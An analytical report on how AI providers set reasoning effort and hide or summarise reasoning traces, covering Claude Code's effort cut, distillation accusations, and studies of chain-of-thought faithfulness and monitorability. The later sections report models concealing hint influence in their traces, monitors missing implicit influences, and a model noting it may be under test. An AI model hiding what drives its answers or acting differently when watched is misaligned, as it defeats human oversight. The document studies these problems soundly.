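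Google has been open about how capacity affects which model users get. In spring 2026, Beebom Gadgets reported that the Gemini app would let users choose between standard and extended thinking, and would switch them to a different model when demand for the Pro model was very high. Users who know about the switch can at least ask again later.

### The lower default in Claude Code

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026 with effort set to high. Some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that, in internal tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, avoided the very long waits, and made users' allowances last longer. Anthropic made medium effort the default for both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on March 4.

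Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and a visible effort selector, and brought back "ultrathink", but most people stayed on medium. On April 7, after 34 days, Anthropic reversed the change and called it "the wrong tradeoff". Users had said they would rather start with more intelligence and lower the effort themselves for simple tasks. When Opus 4.7 arrived later that month, Claude Code ran it at extra-high effort by default.

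Two other faults overlapped with this episode, which makes its effect hard to isolate.

| Dates in 2026 | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | default effort fell from high to medium | long waits, token use and usage limits |
| March 26 to April 10 | a bug kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | faster and cheaper restarts of idle sessions |
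| April 16 to April 20 | an instruction limited most final replies to 100 words | Opus 4.7 was too wordy |

The program was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back to an idle session, but the bug made it do so on every later turn. Claude lost track of why it had made its earlier choices, and its work got worse. The deletions also prevented the system from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some users ran through their allowances faster than expected.

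The bug and the word limit can't explain the complaints from the first three weeks, because neither existed yet. Those complaints are the best evidence that people noticed the lower effort. However, Anthropic found early reports hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the problems users saw differed widely depending on when they used the tool and which features they relied on. Willison (2026), a developer, concluded from Anthropic's account that the complaints were "grounded in real problems."

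Users also objected to how Anthropic had handled the change. AI Tool Briefing's *Claude's Hidden Performance Cut*, an unsigned blog post that dates the change to March 3, says there was no email or changelog entry at the time. Anthropic says it explained the change in a dialog inside the product. Both accounts could be accurate, since someone who runs Claude Code from an automated script wouldn't see a dialog.

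Fortune (2026) reported on April 14 that customers paying for Pro couldn't change the lower default in Claude's desktop version or in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told users that the company would test high effort as the default for Teams and Enterprise customers. Anthropic later said it had restored the higher default a week before Fortune's article, so Cherny's comment may be older than the article.

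### Latency, usage limits or cost

Anthropic's latency explanation is believable. Users had complained about a frozen screen, and medium effort fixed it. A company that wanted to cut reasoning secretly would be unlikely to announce the change in a dialog and then build a selector to help people reverse it. But the freezes came from occasional very long runs, and Anthropic lowered the effort for everyone. A progress display, or a limit on only the longest runs, might have been enough.

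The argument about usage limits overlaps with the cost motive. Anthropic sets the limits itself, and it needs them because tokens are expensive to generate. If high effort used up allowances too quickly, Anthropic could have raised the allowances and paid for the extra reasoning. AI Tool Briefing, citing VentureBeat, reports that Cherny described medium as the best balance of "intelligence, latency and cost for most users." On a flat-rate plan, using fewer tokens makes the user's allowance last longer or lowers Anthropic's costs, and often does both.

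Anthropic described the loss from medium effort as "slightly lower intelligence" but gave no number. It did publish a number for the instruction that limited the length of replies, a 3% drop on one of its evaluations. Comparable figures for medium and high effort would show how much quality Anthropic knowingly gave up for speed.

All three changes were meant to reduce the text that the model wrote or reread, and none of them affected the API, where customers pay by the token. This is what a cost motive would predict. But a concern about waiting times predicts much the same thing, since an API has no screen that can freeze. To separate the explanations, one would need cases in which they predict different defaults:

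| Case | If the reason is latency | If the reason is usage limits | If the reason is the provider's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tool with flat-rate and per-token customers | the same default for both | lower for flat-rate customers | lower for flat-rate customers |
| Subscribers' jobs that run overnight with nobody waiting | high | lower | lower |
| Subscribers who wait at the screen but rarely reach their limit | lower | high | lower |

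If defaults varied in this way, outsiders could learn about a company's motives without access to its internal discussions. But providers often prefer one simple default for everyone, and a uniform default is little evidence of motive. The best evidence would then be internal, such as the savings the company forecast before it made the change, and whether it would have made the change without them.

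Whatever the reason for the original cut, Anthropic returned to high effort after five weeks of complaints, even though this made each flat-rate subscriber more expensive to serve. This suggests that complaints can outweigh the cost motive. Programmers are unusually well placed to complain, because they use the tool all day and can see when its code fails. A subscriber who asks for advice on a contract or a medical question has no comparable test, so a similar cut in the effort spent on those questions could last much longer before anyone objected.

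## Why providers hide reasoning, from o1 to 2026

Customers could judge an effort setting more easily if they could read the reasoning it produced. OpenAI has withheld its models' reasoning since September 12, 2024, when it released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. Google and Anthropic showed raw traces for a while and then stopped.

### OpenAI's reasons in 2024

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, explains the decision to hide the model's reasoning mainly in terms of safety. OpenAI hoped to read the traces for signs of, for example, a model trying to manipulate a user. This works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI said it could not train the traces to follow its content policies or to please users. Traces without this training may contain objectionable text, and OpenAI did not want users to see them.

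In the announcement, OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage as factors but explained neither. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, interpreted "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from training models on its reasoning. He was unhappy with the decision because, as a developer, he wanted to know how a model had handled a complex prompt.

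OpenAI conceded that hiding the trace had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it taught o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer and gave users a model-written summary. It also published traces it had selected, showing o1-preview's reasoning on several difficult problems.

### Open traces in early 2025

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model whose full reasoning traces anyone could read. In February, OpenAI began showing fuller summaries of o3-mini's reasoning, but still not the traces. Anthropic went further on February 24, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its raw reasoning visible.

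Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) explains that visible reasoning makes answers easier to check and helps researchers look for contradictions between a model's reasoning and what it tells the user. Anthropic had not applied Claude's usual character training to the trace, and it warned that the text could seem detached and contain half-baked or misleading thoughts. OpenAI had decided to hide this kind of untrained trace from users.

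Anthropic also saw risks. Attackers could study the reasoning to find ways around Claude's safeguards. More speculatively, a model that learned during training that people would read its reasoning might start to hide some of it. Anthropic encrypted the rare passages that could do serious harm, on subjects such as weapons, and called the feature a research preview that it might not repeat. It did not list distillation by rivals among the downsides.

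### Google and Anthropic switch to summaries

Google had shown Gemini's raw traces in AI Studio, its website for developers to try out models. At its I/O conference in May 2025, it replaced them with summaries. Developers protested in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's forum. Many had used the traces to find where Gemini misread their instructions. One liked the traces because they contained criticisms of his work that the answers left out in favor of praise. Another had canceled a subscription, and a third now found DeepSeek-R1 more valuable than Gemini. One developer complained about billing, saying that customers could "no longer verify the token count".

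The Google employee who replied was Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. He wrote in *Massive Regression* that very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app, so summaries made that product better. He gave no reason for removing raw traces from AI Studio, but he agreed that developers had good uses for them and said Google could explore restoring them there. He also thought they might become a critical requirement as models do more of their work while reasoning.

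Kilpatrick also noted that the API had not returned raw traces for months. This meant that well before the protest, developers who paid by the token could no longer check their bills. In another reply, Google staff conceded that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed for debugging, and the company promised early notice of future changes.

Anthropic made a similar switch on May 22, 2025, with the Claude 4 models, using a smaller model to condense long traces. Anthropic said this was necessary only about 5% of the time because most traces were short enough to show in full. Customers who needed raw traces could ask the sales team about a "Developer Mode". According to Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025), the company said the change would "preserve visibility for users while better securing our models."

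The 5% figure understates the change because Anthropic condensed the longest traces, which held more than 5% of the reasoning tokens that customers paid for. These were also the traces that customers would most want to check for waste.

### What customers can read in 2026

Anthropic has since narrowed what it shows. Claude Opus 4.6 returns a summary by default, with more detail in the first few lines. Since Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, customers get an empty field unless they ask for the summary. Anthropic says the main benefit is speed, because the answer starts to arrive sooner if the server doesn't send the reasoning first. This is a believable reason for the default, since customers can still get the summary by changing one setting, but it doesn't explain why no setting returns the trace.

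Customers also cannot reliably get the reasoning by asking the model for it. Several recent Claude models may refuse when asked to write out their internal reasoning in the answer, and the API labels such a refusal "reasoning_extraction".

Anthropic summarizes even some text that its models write for people to read. During long tasks, several recent Claude models can write progress updates on what they have found and what they will do next. The customer receives a summary of each update but pays for the full update. It is hard to see how monitoring could justify this, because the model wrote the update for the user.

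OpenAI may require customers to pass an identity check called organization verification before it provides summaries from its latest reasoning models, "to ensure safe deployment." A customer who hasn't passed it pays the same rate for the reasoning and may see none of it. Google has not brought raw traces back to its API.

All three companies can still send customers an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which customers return with their next request. OpenAI can also keep the reasoning on its own servers between requests, so its encrypted copies are for customers who don't let it store their data. Google added a similar feature, called thought signatures, around the time it introduced summaries.

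Anthropic includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning with each block of reasoning, even when the readable field is empty. When a customer sends the copy back, the API checks that Claude wrote it. On recent models, the API also checks whether the customer has changed an earlier part of the conversation, and may reject the request if so. Copies from the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5, work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. Customers may therefore have stored copies of all the reasoning they paid for that only Anthropic can read.

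### How a trace helps to train a rival

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the useful responses and trains a "student" model to produce similar text. If the developer has only the answers, the student has to learn how to reach them without examples of the teacher's reasoning. A reasoning trace also shows how the teacher divided up the problem, which approaches it dropped and how it caught its mistakes.

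If a rival sent 5,000 requests like the one priced earlier, each with 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer, the output would cost $660 at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, including $600 for reasoning.

| | Cost of output | Text the rival can train on |
|---|---|---|
| Provider hides the traces | $660 | 1.5 million tokens |
| Provider shows the traces | $660 | 16.5 million tokens |

Hiding the traces leaves the rival with one eleventh of the text for the same money, but the answers alone can still be useful. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, whose traces OpenAI was already hiding, and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a large Qwen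 model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to use one expensive query repeatedly.

It is also not entirely clear what a student model learns from a trace. Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of the raw text. The article also describes experiments in which models trained on false traces with correct results learned to solve problems as well as models trained on carefully selected traces. This suggests that the quality of the reasoning matters less than providers may assume. Traces may still be useful to a rival, though, since even the false ones gave the student model something to imitate.

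### The distillation accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each reported attempts to copy their models. According to Just Security, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which many legitimate customers would exceed. Google described one attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. In April, the White House warned in a memo that distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

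The most detailed accusation came on September 8, in a joint advisory on distillation by the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions by buying access from gray-market resellers and sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

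The agencies list extracting reasoning among the advanced tactics. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that DeepSeek allegedly prompted models to narrate their reasoning step by step, despite the providers' restrictions. Refusals like Anthropic's are meant to block such requests. Tying encrypted reasoning to one account would also hinder a reseller that spreads a conversation over many accounts, though Anthropic hasn't given that as its purpose.

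Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek used Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, among others, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 a month before Claude 3.7 came out, and GPT-5 came out only in August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. They also list GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model with readable traces, among the models Moonshot used, which is a poor example of extracting something secret. SecureWorld notes that the agencies infer the Chinese government's awareness without presenting direct evidence.

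In the replies Reuters reported in November, the dispute was more about how much distillation matters and whether it is improper than about whether it happens. When American officials raised the issue at a meeting in Chengdu in July, two months before the advisory, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne notes that distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competing ones.

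If the accusations are accurate, hiding the traces has not stopped distillation. The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi-K3 partly on output from Claude Fable 5, which never shows its raw reasoning. Hiding them may still have made the copying slower or less effective, but nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

The agencies also advise providers to subtly alter the responses they send to suspected distillers, and SecureWorld lists less reasoning as one possible alteration. Providers would not tell the suspects, because they could then find a way around it. A legitimate paying customer that sends unusually many requests could be mistaken for a distiller and get worse answers without knowing why. This would be deliberate underprovision, and hidden traces would make it very hard to detect.

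### What each reason can justify

Some reasons for hiding a trace justify more secrecy than others. The last row of this table is a motive that no provider has given, included for comparison.

| Reason | Hide the text from customers? | Keep the count from being checked? | Refuse a trusted auditor? | Would it hold if reasoning were free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring an untrained trace | perhaps | no | no | yes |
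| User experience | only by default | no | no | yes |
| Preventing distillation | yes | no | no | yes |
| Preventing other misuse | yes, at least in part | no | no | yes |
| Concealing waste or false counts | yes | yes | yes | mostly no |

A trace's usefulness for **monitoring** depends on how the company trains it, which is separate from who reads it. OpenAI has found that strong training pressure on the trace can teach a model to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. Anthropic demonstrated with Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a company can show customers an untrained trace without applying this pressure. The better argument for hiding the trace is that customers would complain about rude or alarming passages, and the company might then train the model to leave them out.

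Hiding the trace from customers doesn't guarantee that it won't affect the model's reward during training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that it had accidentally trained some recent models with traces visible to graders, the models whose scores help determine the reward. Anthropic had made the same mistake with several models, including Opus 4.6. Redwood, an outside research group, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which included evidence that its mistake hadn't damaged monitoring. Monitoring still appears to be a serious reason for hiding traces. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reading traces can reveal misbehavior far better than watching only a model's actions and answers.

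**User experience** is a good reason to keep pages of rough work out of a chat window, but a provider can do that by hiding the trace by default and letting developers turn it on. Developers using Google's models asked for this option, and Kilpatrick accepted that they had a use for it.

Preventing distillation is the strongest reason to hide reasoning text from all customers, because a provider can't easily tell which of them will use it to train a rival model. This reason would be just as strong if reasoning were free, and arguably stronger, since copying would cost less. Preventing other misuse, such as studying the trace to defeat a safeguard, justifies hiding some passages from everyone. Anthropic encrypted only those passages in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning.

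None of these reasons applies to hiding the number of tokens, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all report. But customers can no longer check that number by counting the tokens in the text, and the providers have given them no other way to check it.

These reasons also don't rule out a token audit, in which someone other than the provider checks whether the billed count is right. An auditor can sign a contract not to train models on what it reads. Anthropic was prepared to discuss raw traces with selected customers in 2025, so access under contract is plausible. The US agencies also want providers to treat safety researchers and outside evaluators differently from suspected distillers. Customers already store encrypted traces, so an auditor with access to the decrypted text could compare a sample of them with the bills.

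### Whether billing was a motive

There is no direct public evidence that any of these companies hid traces to protect its billing. They don't mention billing in their explanations, though a company with that motive would be unlikely to say so. The developer who complained on Google's forum described an effect of the change but gave no evidence of why Google made it.

If billing were the main motive, we would expect providers to hide traces from customers who pay per token and to care less about hiding them from everyone else. Google's changes partly fit this pattern, since it removed raw traces from the API months before it removed them from AI Studio. But an API is also the easiest place to collect traces in bulk, so a company worried about distillation would start there too.

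A billing motive explains OpenAI's decision less well, because the company hid o1's traces from ChatGPT subscribers as well as from API customers. This doesn't completely clear the company, since hiding traces can conceal excess reasoning from customers who pay by the token and cuts in reasoning from subscribers who pay a flat fee. A provider that wanted to avoid scrutiny in general would therefore hide traces from everyone, as would one that feared distillation.

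Kambhampati told VentureBeat that OpenAI may have hidden the traces because people would notice how incoherent they were, an explanation he called cynical. He said that DeepSeek-R1 had produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" while solving a simple planning problem. That is very roughly 20,000 tokens, which would cost $0.80 at Astra's rate, and a customer who read them would have reason to question the charge. Of the critics' explanations, this comes closest to a billing motive, but it is a guess about OpenAI based on another company's model.

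Fear of distillation explains more of the record than billing does, including the identity checks, the refusals to write out reasoning and the limits on encrypted copies. None of these would do much to protect a padded bill. But a provider could have both motives, and one that hides traces for fear of rivals still benefits when customers can't see waste. Internal documents from the time of each decision could show which motives mattered. An offer to verify token counts without revealing the text could also help, because a provider that refused it could no longer cite distillation as its reason.

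### Whether open rivals changed disclosure

DeepSeek seems to have put some pressure on its American competitors in early 2025. OpenAI expanded its summaries within weeks of R1's release, and Anthropic showed raw traces soon afterward. But Anthropic gave trust and research as its reasons, and it may have planned the feature before R1 appeared.

Any such pressure was brief. By the end of May 2025, Google and Anthropic had both moved to summaries, although R1 was still available and some developers using Google's models were threatening to leave. We would expect this if most customers choose a model for its answers and price, and only a minority will switch to read the reasoning.

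Open rivals may even have made American providers more secretive. As Chinese models improved, the providers came to believe that their own models' output had contributed to the improvement. Anthropic stopped returning reasoning summaries by default about two months after it reported the fraudulent accounts, though the only reason it has given is speed.

Customers who want full traces can still get them from open-weight models such as Kimi-K3. Anyone can read Kimi-K3's traces, including anything in them that it learned from Claude Fable 5.

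## What a reasoning summary tells the customer

Customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google see only a summary of the reasoning they pay for. The summary often helps them follow an answer, but they can't use it to check whether the bill is right, and it may leave out the passage that explains a mistake.

### How Anthropic makes and bills a summary

A second model condenses Claude's reasoning with little delay, so the customer can read the summary as it arrives. Claude never receives the summary and bases its answer on the full trace, so a poor summary doesn't make the answer worse.

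Since the bill covers the full trace, Anthropic warns customers that the billed count won't match the text they see.

Even an empty reasoning field shows that the model reasoned, though not how much. If Claude skips reasoning on a simple request, the API sends no reasoning block.

### Why the length is no guide to the count

Anthropic demonstrates its summaries with a request for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary names Euclid's algorithm, lists three divisions and gives the result, 21. The same few lines could summarize a trace of 60 tokens, or one of 2,000 tokens in which the model repeated the divisions and then checked them by another method.

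A summary can also be long when the task is trivial. In an example from OpenAI, a model set to low reasoning effort answers a question about the capital of France in six words, while the summary of its reasoning is nearly 80 words long. OpenAI has several summarizers, some concise and some detailed, and models differ in which ones they support. A summary's length therefore depends partly on which summarizer produced it.

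Customers who want a summary sometimes don't get one. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three prompt settings. The summary was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases, although the average bill included 1,700 to 3,500 reasoning tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem when testing GPT-6 Astra, the September 2026 predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. Up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

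Security researchers have recovered some hidden traces and compared them with the summaries. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Claude's hidden reasoning on programming-contest problems was about five times as long as the displayed summary.

A customer who checks a bill with that ratio can't tell overcharging from overprovision. Suppose a 600-token summary implies about 3,000 reasoning tokens, but the usage record shows 6,000. The provider may have overcharged, or the model may have repeated its reasoning, which adds tokens but no new ideas for the summary to include. The summary could look the same in both cases. The provider can also change the ratio at any time by changing its summarizer.

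### Checking a bill, debugging an answer, catching bad behavior

How much a summary is worth depends on what the customer wants from it.

| Use | What the reader needs | What a summary keeps | What the full trace would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the bill | every token | a sign that the model reasoned | text to count |
| Debugging an answer | the step that went wrong | usually the main approach | doubts, abandoned approaches, misread instructions |
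| Watching for bad behavior | any sentence that reveals a motive or an outside influence | that sentence, if the summarizer kept it | that sentence, if the model wrote it |

Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, which matters to customers who use them for debugging. This is probably true of most summaries, but the researchers who recovered hidden traces found exceptions. One summary left out all the mathematics and covered only the end of the trace, where the model was deciding how to format its answer. In another case, the model remembered a value, was unsure of it, and then calculated it correctly, but the summary presented the remembered value as definite. In eight cases, the summary gave the answer before the trace had reached it.

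The researchers used AI tools to pick out suspicious cases and then read the pairs themselves, so their results show which errors occur but don't reliably show how common they are. Even so, a summary that gives the answer too early could mislead a customer who is looking for overthinking, because the model would seem to have kept reasoning long after it had found the answer.

The closest evidence on catching bad behavior comes from *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which gave open-weight models questions with misleading hints and compared their traces with their answers. Someone who read only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the trace acknowledged the hint's influence. The figure was above 90% for GPT-OSS-120B and Step-3.5-Flash, though Step's rate is partly due to answers that were cut off. The reverse, where the answer mentioned the hint but the trace did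 not, happened only 0.5% of the time.

A customer who sees a summary should do better than one who sees only the answer, provided the summary includes the admission. But the admission may be a single sentence in several pages of calculation, and a model summarizing the main ideas could reasonably leave it out.

Access to traces also affects what outside safety testers can learn. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had two days to test a version of GPT-6 Astra whose reasoning it could read. At extra-high effort, Astra mentioned in 41.1% of samples that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that Astra's good behavior in the tests was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Apollo couldn't make the same comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor,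 because it had no access to that model's traces.

### What even a full trace leaves out

A trace is faithful if it describes what actually led the model to its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, the trace often did not mention it. FoxxeLabs' *Cross-Industry AI Safety Coalition Warns of Shrinking Window for AI Reasoning Oversight* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, though both models are now old.

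Newer results are mixed. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, only 11.8% of the influenced cases had no acknowledgment in either the trace or the answer. But those hints were explicit. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared explicit influences with implicit ones. It used five monitors, meaning AI models with instructions to read a trace and decide whether the influence had affected the answer. The researchers also counted how often at least one of the five detected it:

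| Setting | Explicit influence | Implicit influence |
|---|---|---|
| First | 88% | 27% |
| Third | 62% | 21% |

Behavior actually changed in all these cases, so the monitors missed roughly three quarters or more of the implicit influences even with access to the whole trace.

Full disclosure would therefore help with the three uses to different degrees. Customers could count the tokens in the text, and developers could see many mistakes that a summary leaves out. Full disclosure would also be clearly better than the answer alone for catching bad behavior, although a trace that showed none wouldn't prove that none had occurred.

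### Who pays for readable reasoning

Researchers call a model monitorable if someone who reads its reasoning can detect what it is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* tests how well a monitor can answer questions about another model's behavior, such as whether a hint changed its answer, which steps it took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a programming task. Monitors generally did better when the reasoning traces were longer.

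However, competition on cost per task, flat-rate plans and limited chip capacity all give a provider reason to shorten reasoning, even if the margin on each token rewards longer reasoning. Customers who can't read the trace have no reason to pay extra for a readable one. A readable trace mostly benefits the provider's own safety staff and people whom a misbehaving model might harm, and they don't choose which model the customer buys. A provider under price pressure may therefore shorten reasoning more than is good for monitoring.

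Early studies disagreed about whether shortening reasoning traces makes them less revealing. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that a length penalty made reasoning harder to monitor in toy tasks. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that penalizing word count had no consistent effect, though their models learned to cheat while reasoning in Chinese.

### Fifteen ways to shorten a trace

The broadest comparison comes from Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for the reasoning trace.) They trained three small open-weight models on 2,223 competition mathematics problems with three methods:

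| Method | What the training rewards |
|---|---|
| ThinkPrune | a correct answer within a fixed token limit |
| L1 | a correct answer, minus a penalty for missing a target length given in the prompt |
| GLP | a correct answer, with a bonus if it is shorter than other answers to the same question and a penalty if it is longer |

They ran L1 with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, so each model had five shortened versions, or fifteen in all.

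To measure faithfulness, the researchers showed other AI models one of the trained model's answers and asked them to predict its answer to a similar question. A faithful trace should make this easier. If *a* is the share of correct predictions, the score is

faithfulness = (*a* with trace − *a* without trace) / (1 − *a* without trace)

For example, if the trace raises correct predictions from 70% to 80%, errors fall by a third, from 30% to 20%, and the score is 33%.

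Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 cases, but the amount of shortening was a poor guide to the loss:

| Model and method | Cut in trace length | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, GLP | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, GLP | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

ThinkPrune also shortened the traces of Qwen3-8B by 42% and those of Olmo3-7B by 29% without lowering faithfulness.

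Most of the loss came from the models' answers becoming less consistent. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for almost nobody else, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its traces. After L1 training with the middle target, it predicted diabetes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic glucose levels, about half for those with prediabetic levels and a quarter for those with normal levels. It still named prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor in its traces, but its answers no longer reliably matched the patient's glucose level. Its faithfulness score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

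This affects customers even if they never see a trace. The shortened model costs them less per diagnosis, but it may give different diagnoses when someone submits the same patient's data twice.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured monitorability separately. They gave the models information about a user's opinions, or added a sentence to a medical question claiming that most colleagues favored a particular wrong answer. A monitor then read the trace to see whether this had influenced the model. The score is roughly the share of influenced cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly clears, so a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores about 0.72.

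Shorter traces still revealed when a model was trying to please the user. Even with traces up to 70% shorter, no version scored more than 0.08 below the original model. On the medical questions, most versions lost 0.1 or less, but L1 with the 512-token target lost more than 0.2 on all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B.

The researchers found two ways the influence became hidden. With Qwen3-8B, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the added sentence in 40% of responses, up from 6% before training, because the trace no longer mentioned it. Qwen3-4B often still mentioned the colleagues' opinion but presented it as agreeing with its own medical argument. A summary of such a trace would give a plausible clinical reason for an answer that the model had taken from the prompt.

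The length of a trace mattered less than how much training had shortened it. The most compressed version of Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49 on the medical questions, while Qwen scored 0.83. A provider that wants to cut costs can apparently remove a good deal of reasoning before monitoring suffers, but the study covered only small models on short tasks, not agents.

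### Repairing a compressed trace

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker et al., 2026) tested a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, by training it with a length penalty. An AI judge rated the model's traces from 0 to 4 on coverage (whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer) and on legibility (whether a person can follow it), two measures taken from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). Over 200 training steps, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on difficult science questions, and it also fell on mathematics and general knowledge.

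The second stage of training rewarded traces that carry more information about the answer. For each question, the model writes a group of traces with answers, and each trace earns

reward = [log *P*(answer given its own trace) − log(average *P*(answer given each trace in the group))] / tokens in the answer

*P* is the probability that the model assigns to the answer. The reward is high if a trace makes its own answer much more likely than the group's traces do on average. A vague trace that could lead to any answer gets no reward. The researchers also penalized changes in how the model gets from a given trace to an answer, so that it couldn't raise its score by inventing a private code.

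On the science questions, this recovered 56% of the lost monitorability, bringing the score back to about 3.66, and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% and kept 73% of the savings.

The losses were small to begin with, about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, and the scores depend on one AI judge. But the experiment suggests that the trade-off between price and readability isn't fixed. A provider could sell reasoning that is both fairly short and fairly readable if it paid for a second stage of training. The benefit would go mostly to the provider's own monitors, so customers may not reward it for the expense.

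### GPT-6 Astra's shorter traces

Commercial models now show a similar loss. According to OpenAI's system card, a monitor that reads only the reasoning catches less with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. Most of the gap arises because Astra's traces are shorter and often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs, and because more of them are empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length.

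In other tests it did not. When a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answer to a health question, the trace gave what looked like an independent reason, much as Qwen3-4B's had. But Astra's final answers mentioned such influences more often than Sol's, which helps customers because they can read the answers.

Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the tasks it can manage this way have become about ten times longer, but the critical commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that the model may have seen some of the test problems in training.

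In the card, OpenAI links the decline to Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning, and does not say that it shortened the traces to save money. It is fairly confident that it applied no significant direct pressure by grading the traces. *Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that capability explains the whole decline, because the drop is larger than earlier trends would predict. It points to another possible cause, recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do more internal computation before it writes each token. OpenAI says that Astra uses only a little recurrent depth and that the effect is minimal.

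A model that needs less written reasoning can be both cheaper for the customer and harder to monitor. The token count also becomes a poorer measure of the work behind an answer, because it excludes computation that produces no text.

### Promises to keep reasoning readable

In 2025, more than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and elsewhere published a position paper on monitoring AI models' reasoning. *Chain of thought monitorability*, a post introducing the paper, argues that readable reasoning was a lucky development that companies should try to preserve. It says monitoring might not work for a superintelligent system, but even a few more years of it would give researchers time to study capable models. According to TechRepublic's *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box*, the paper recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

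Some companies have since gone further:

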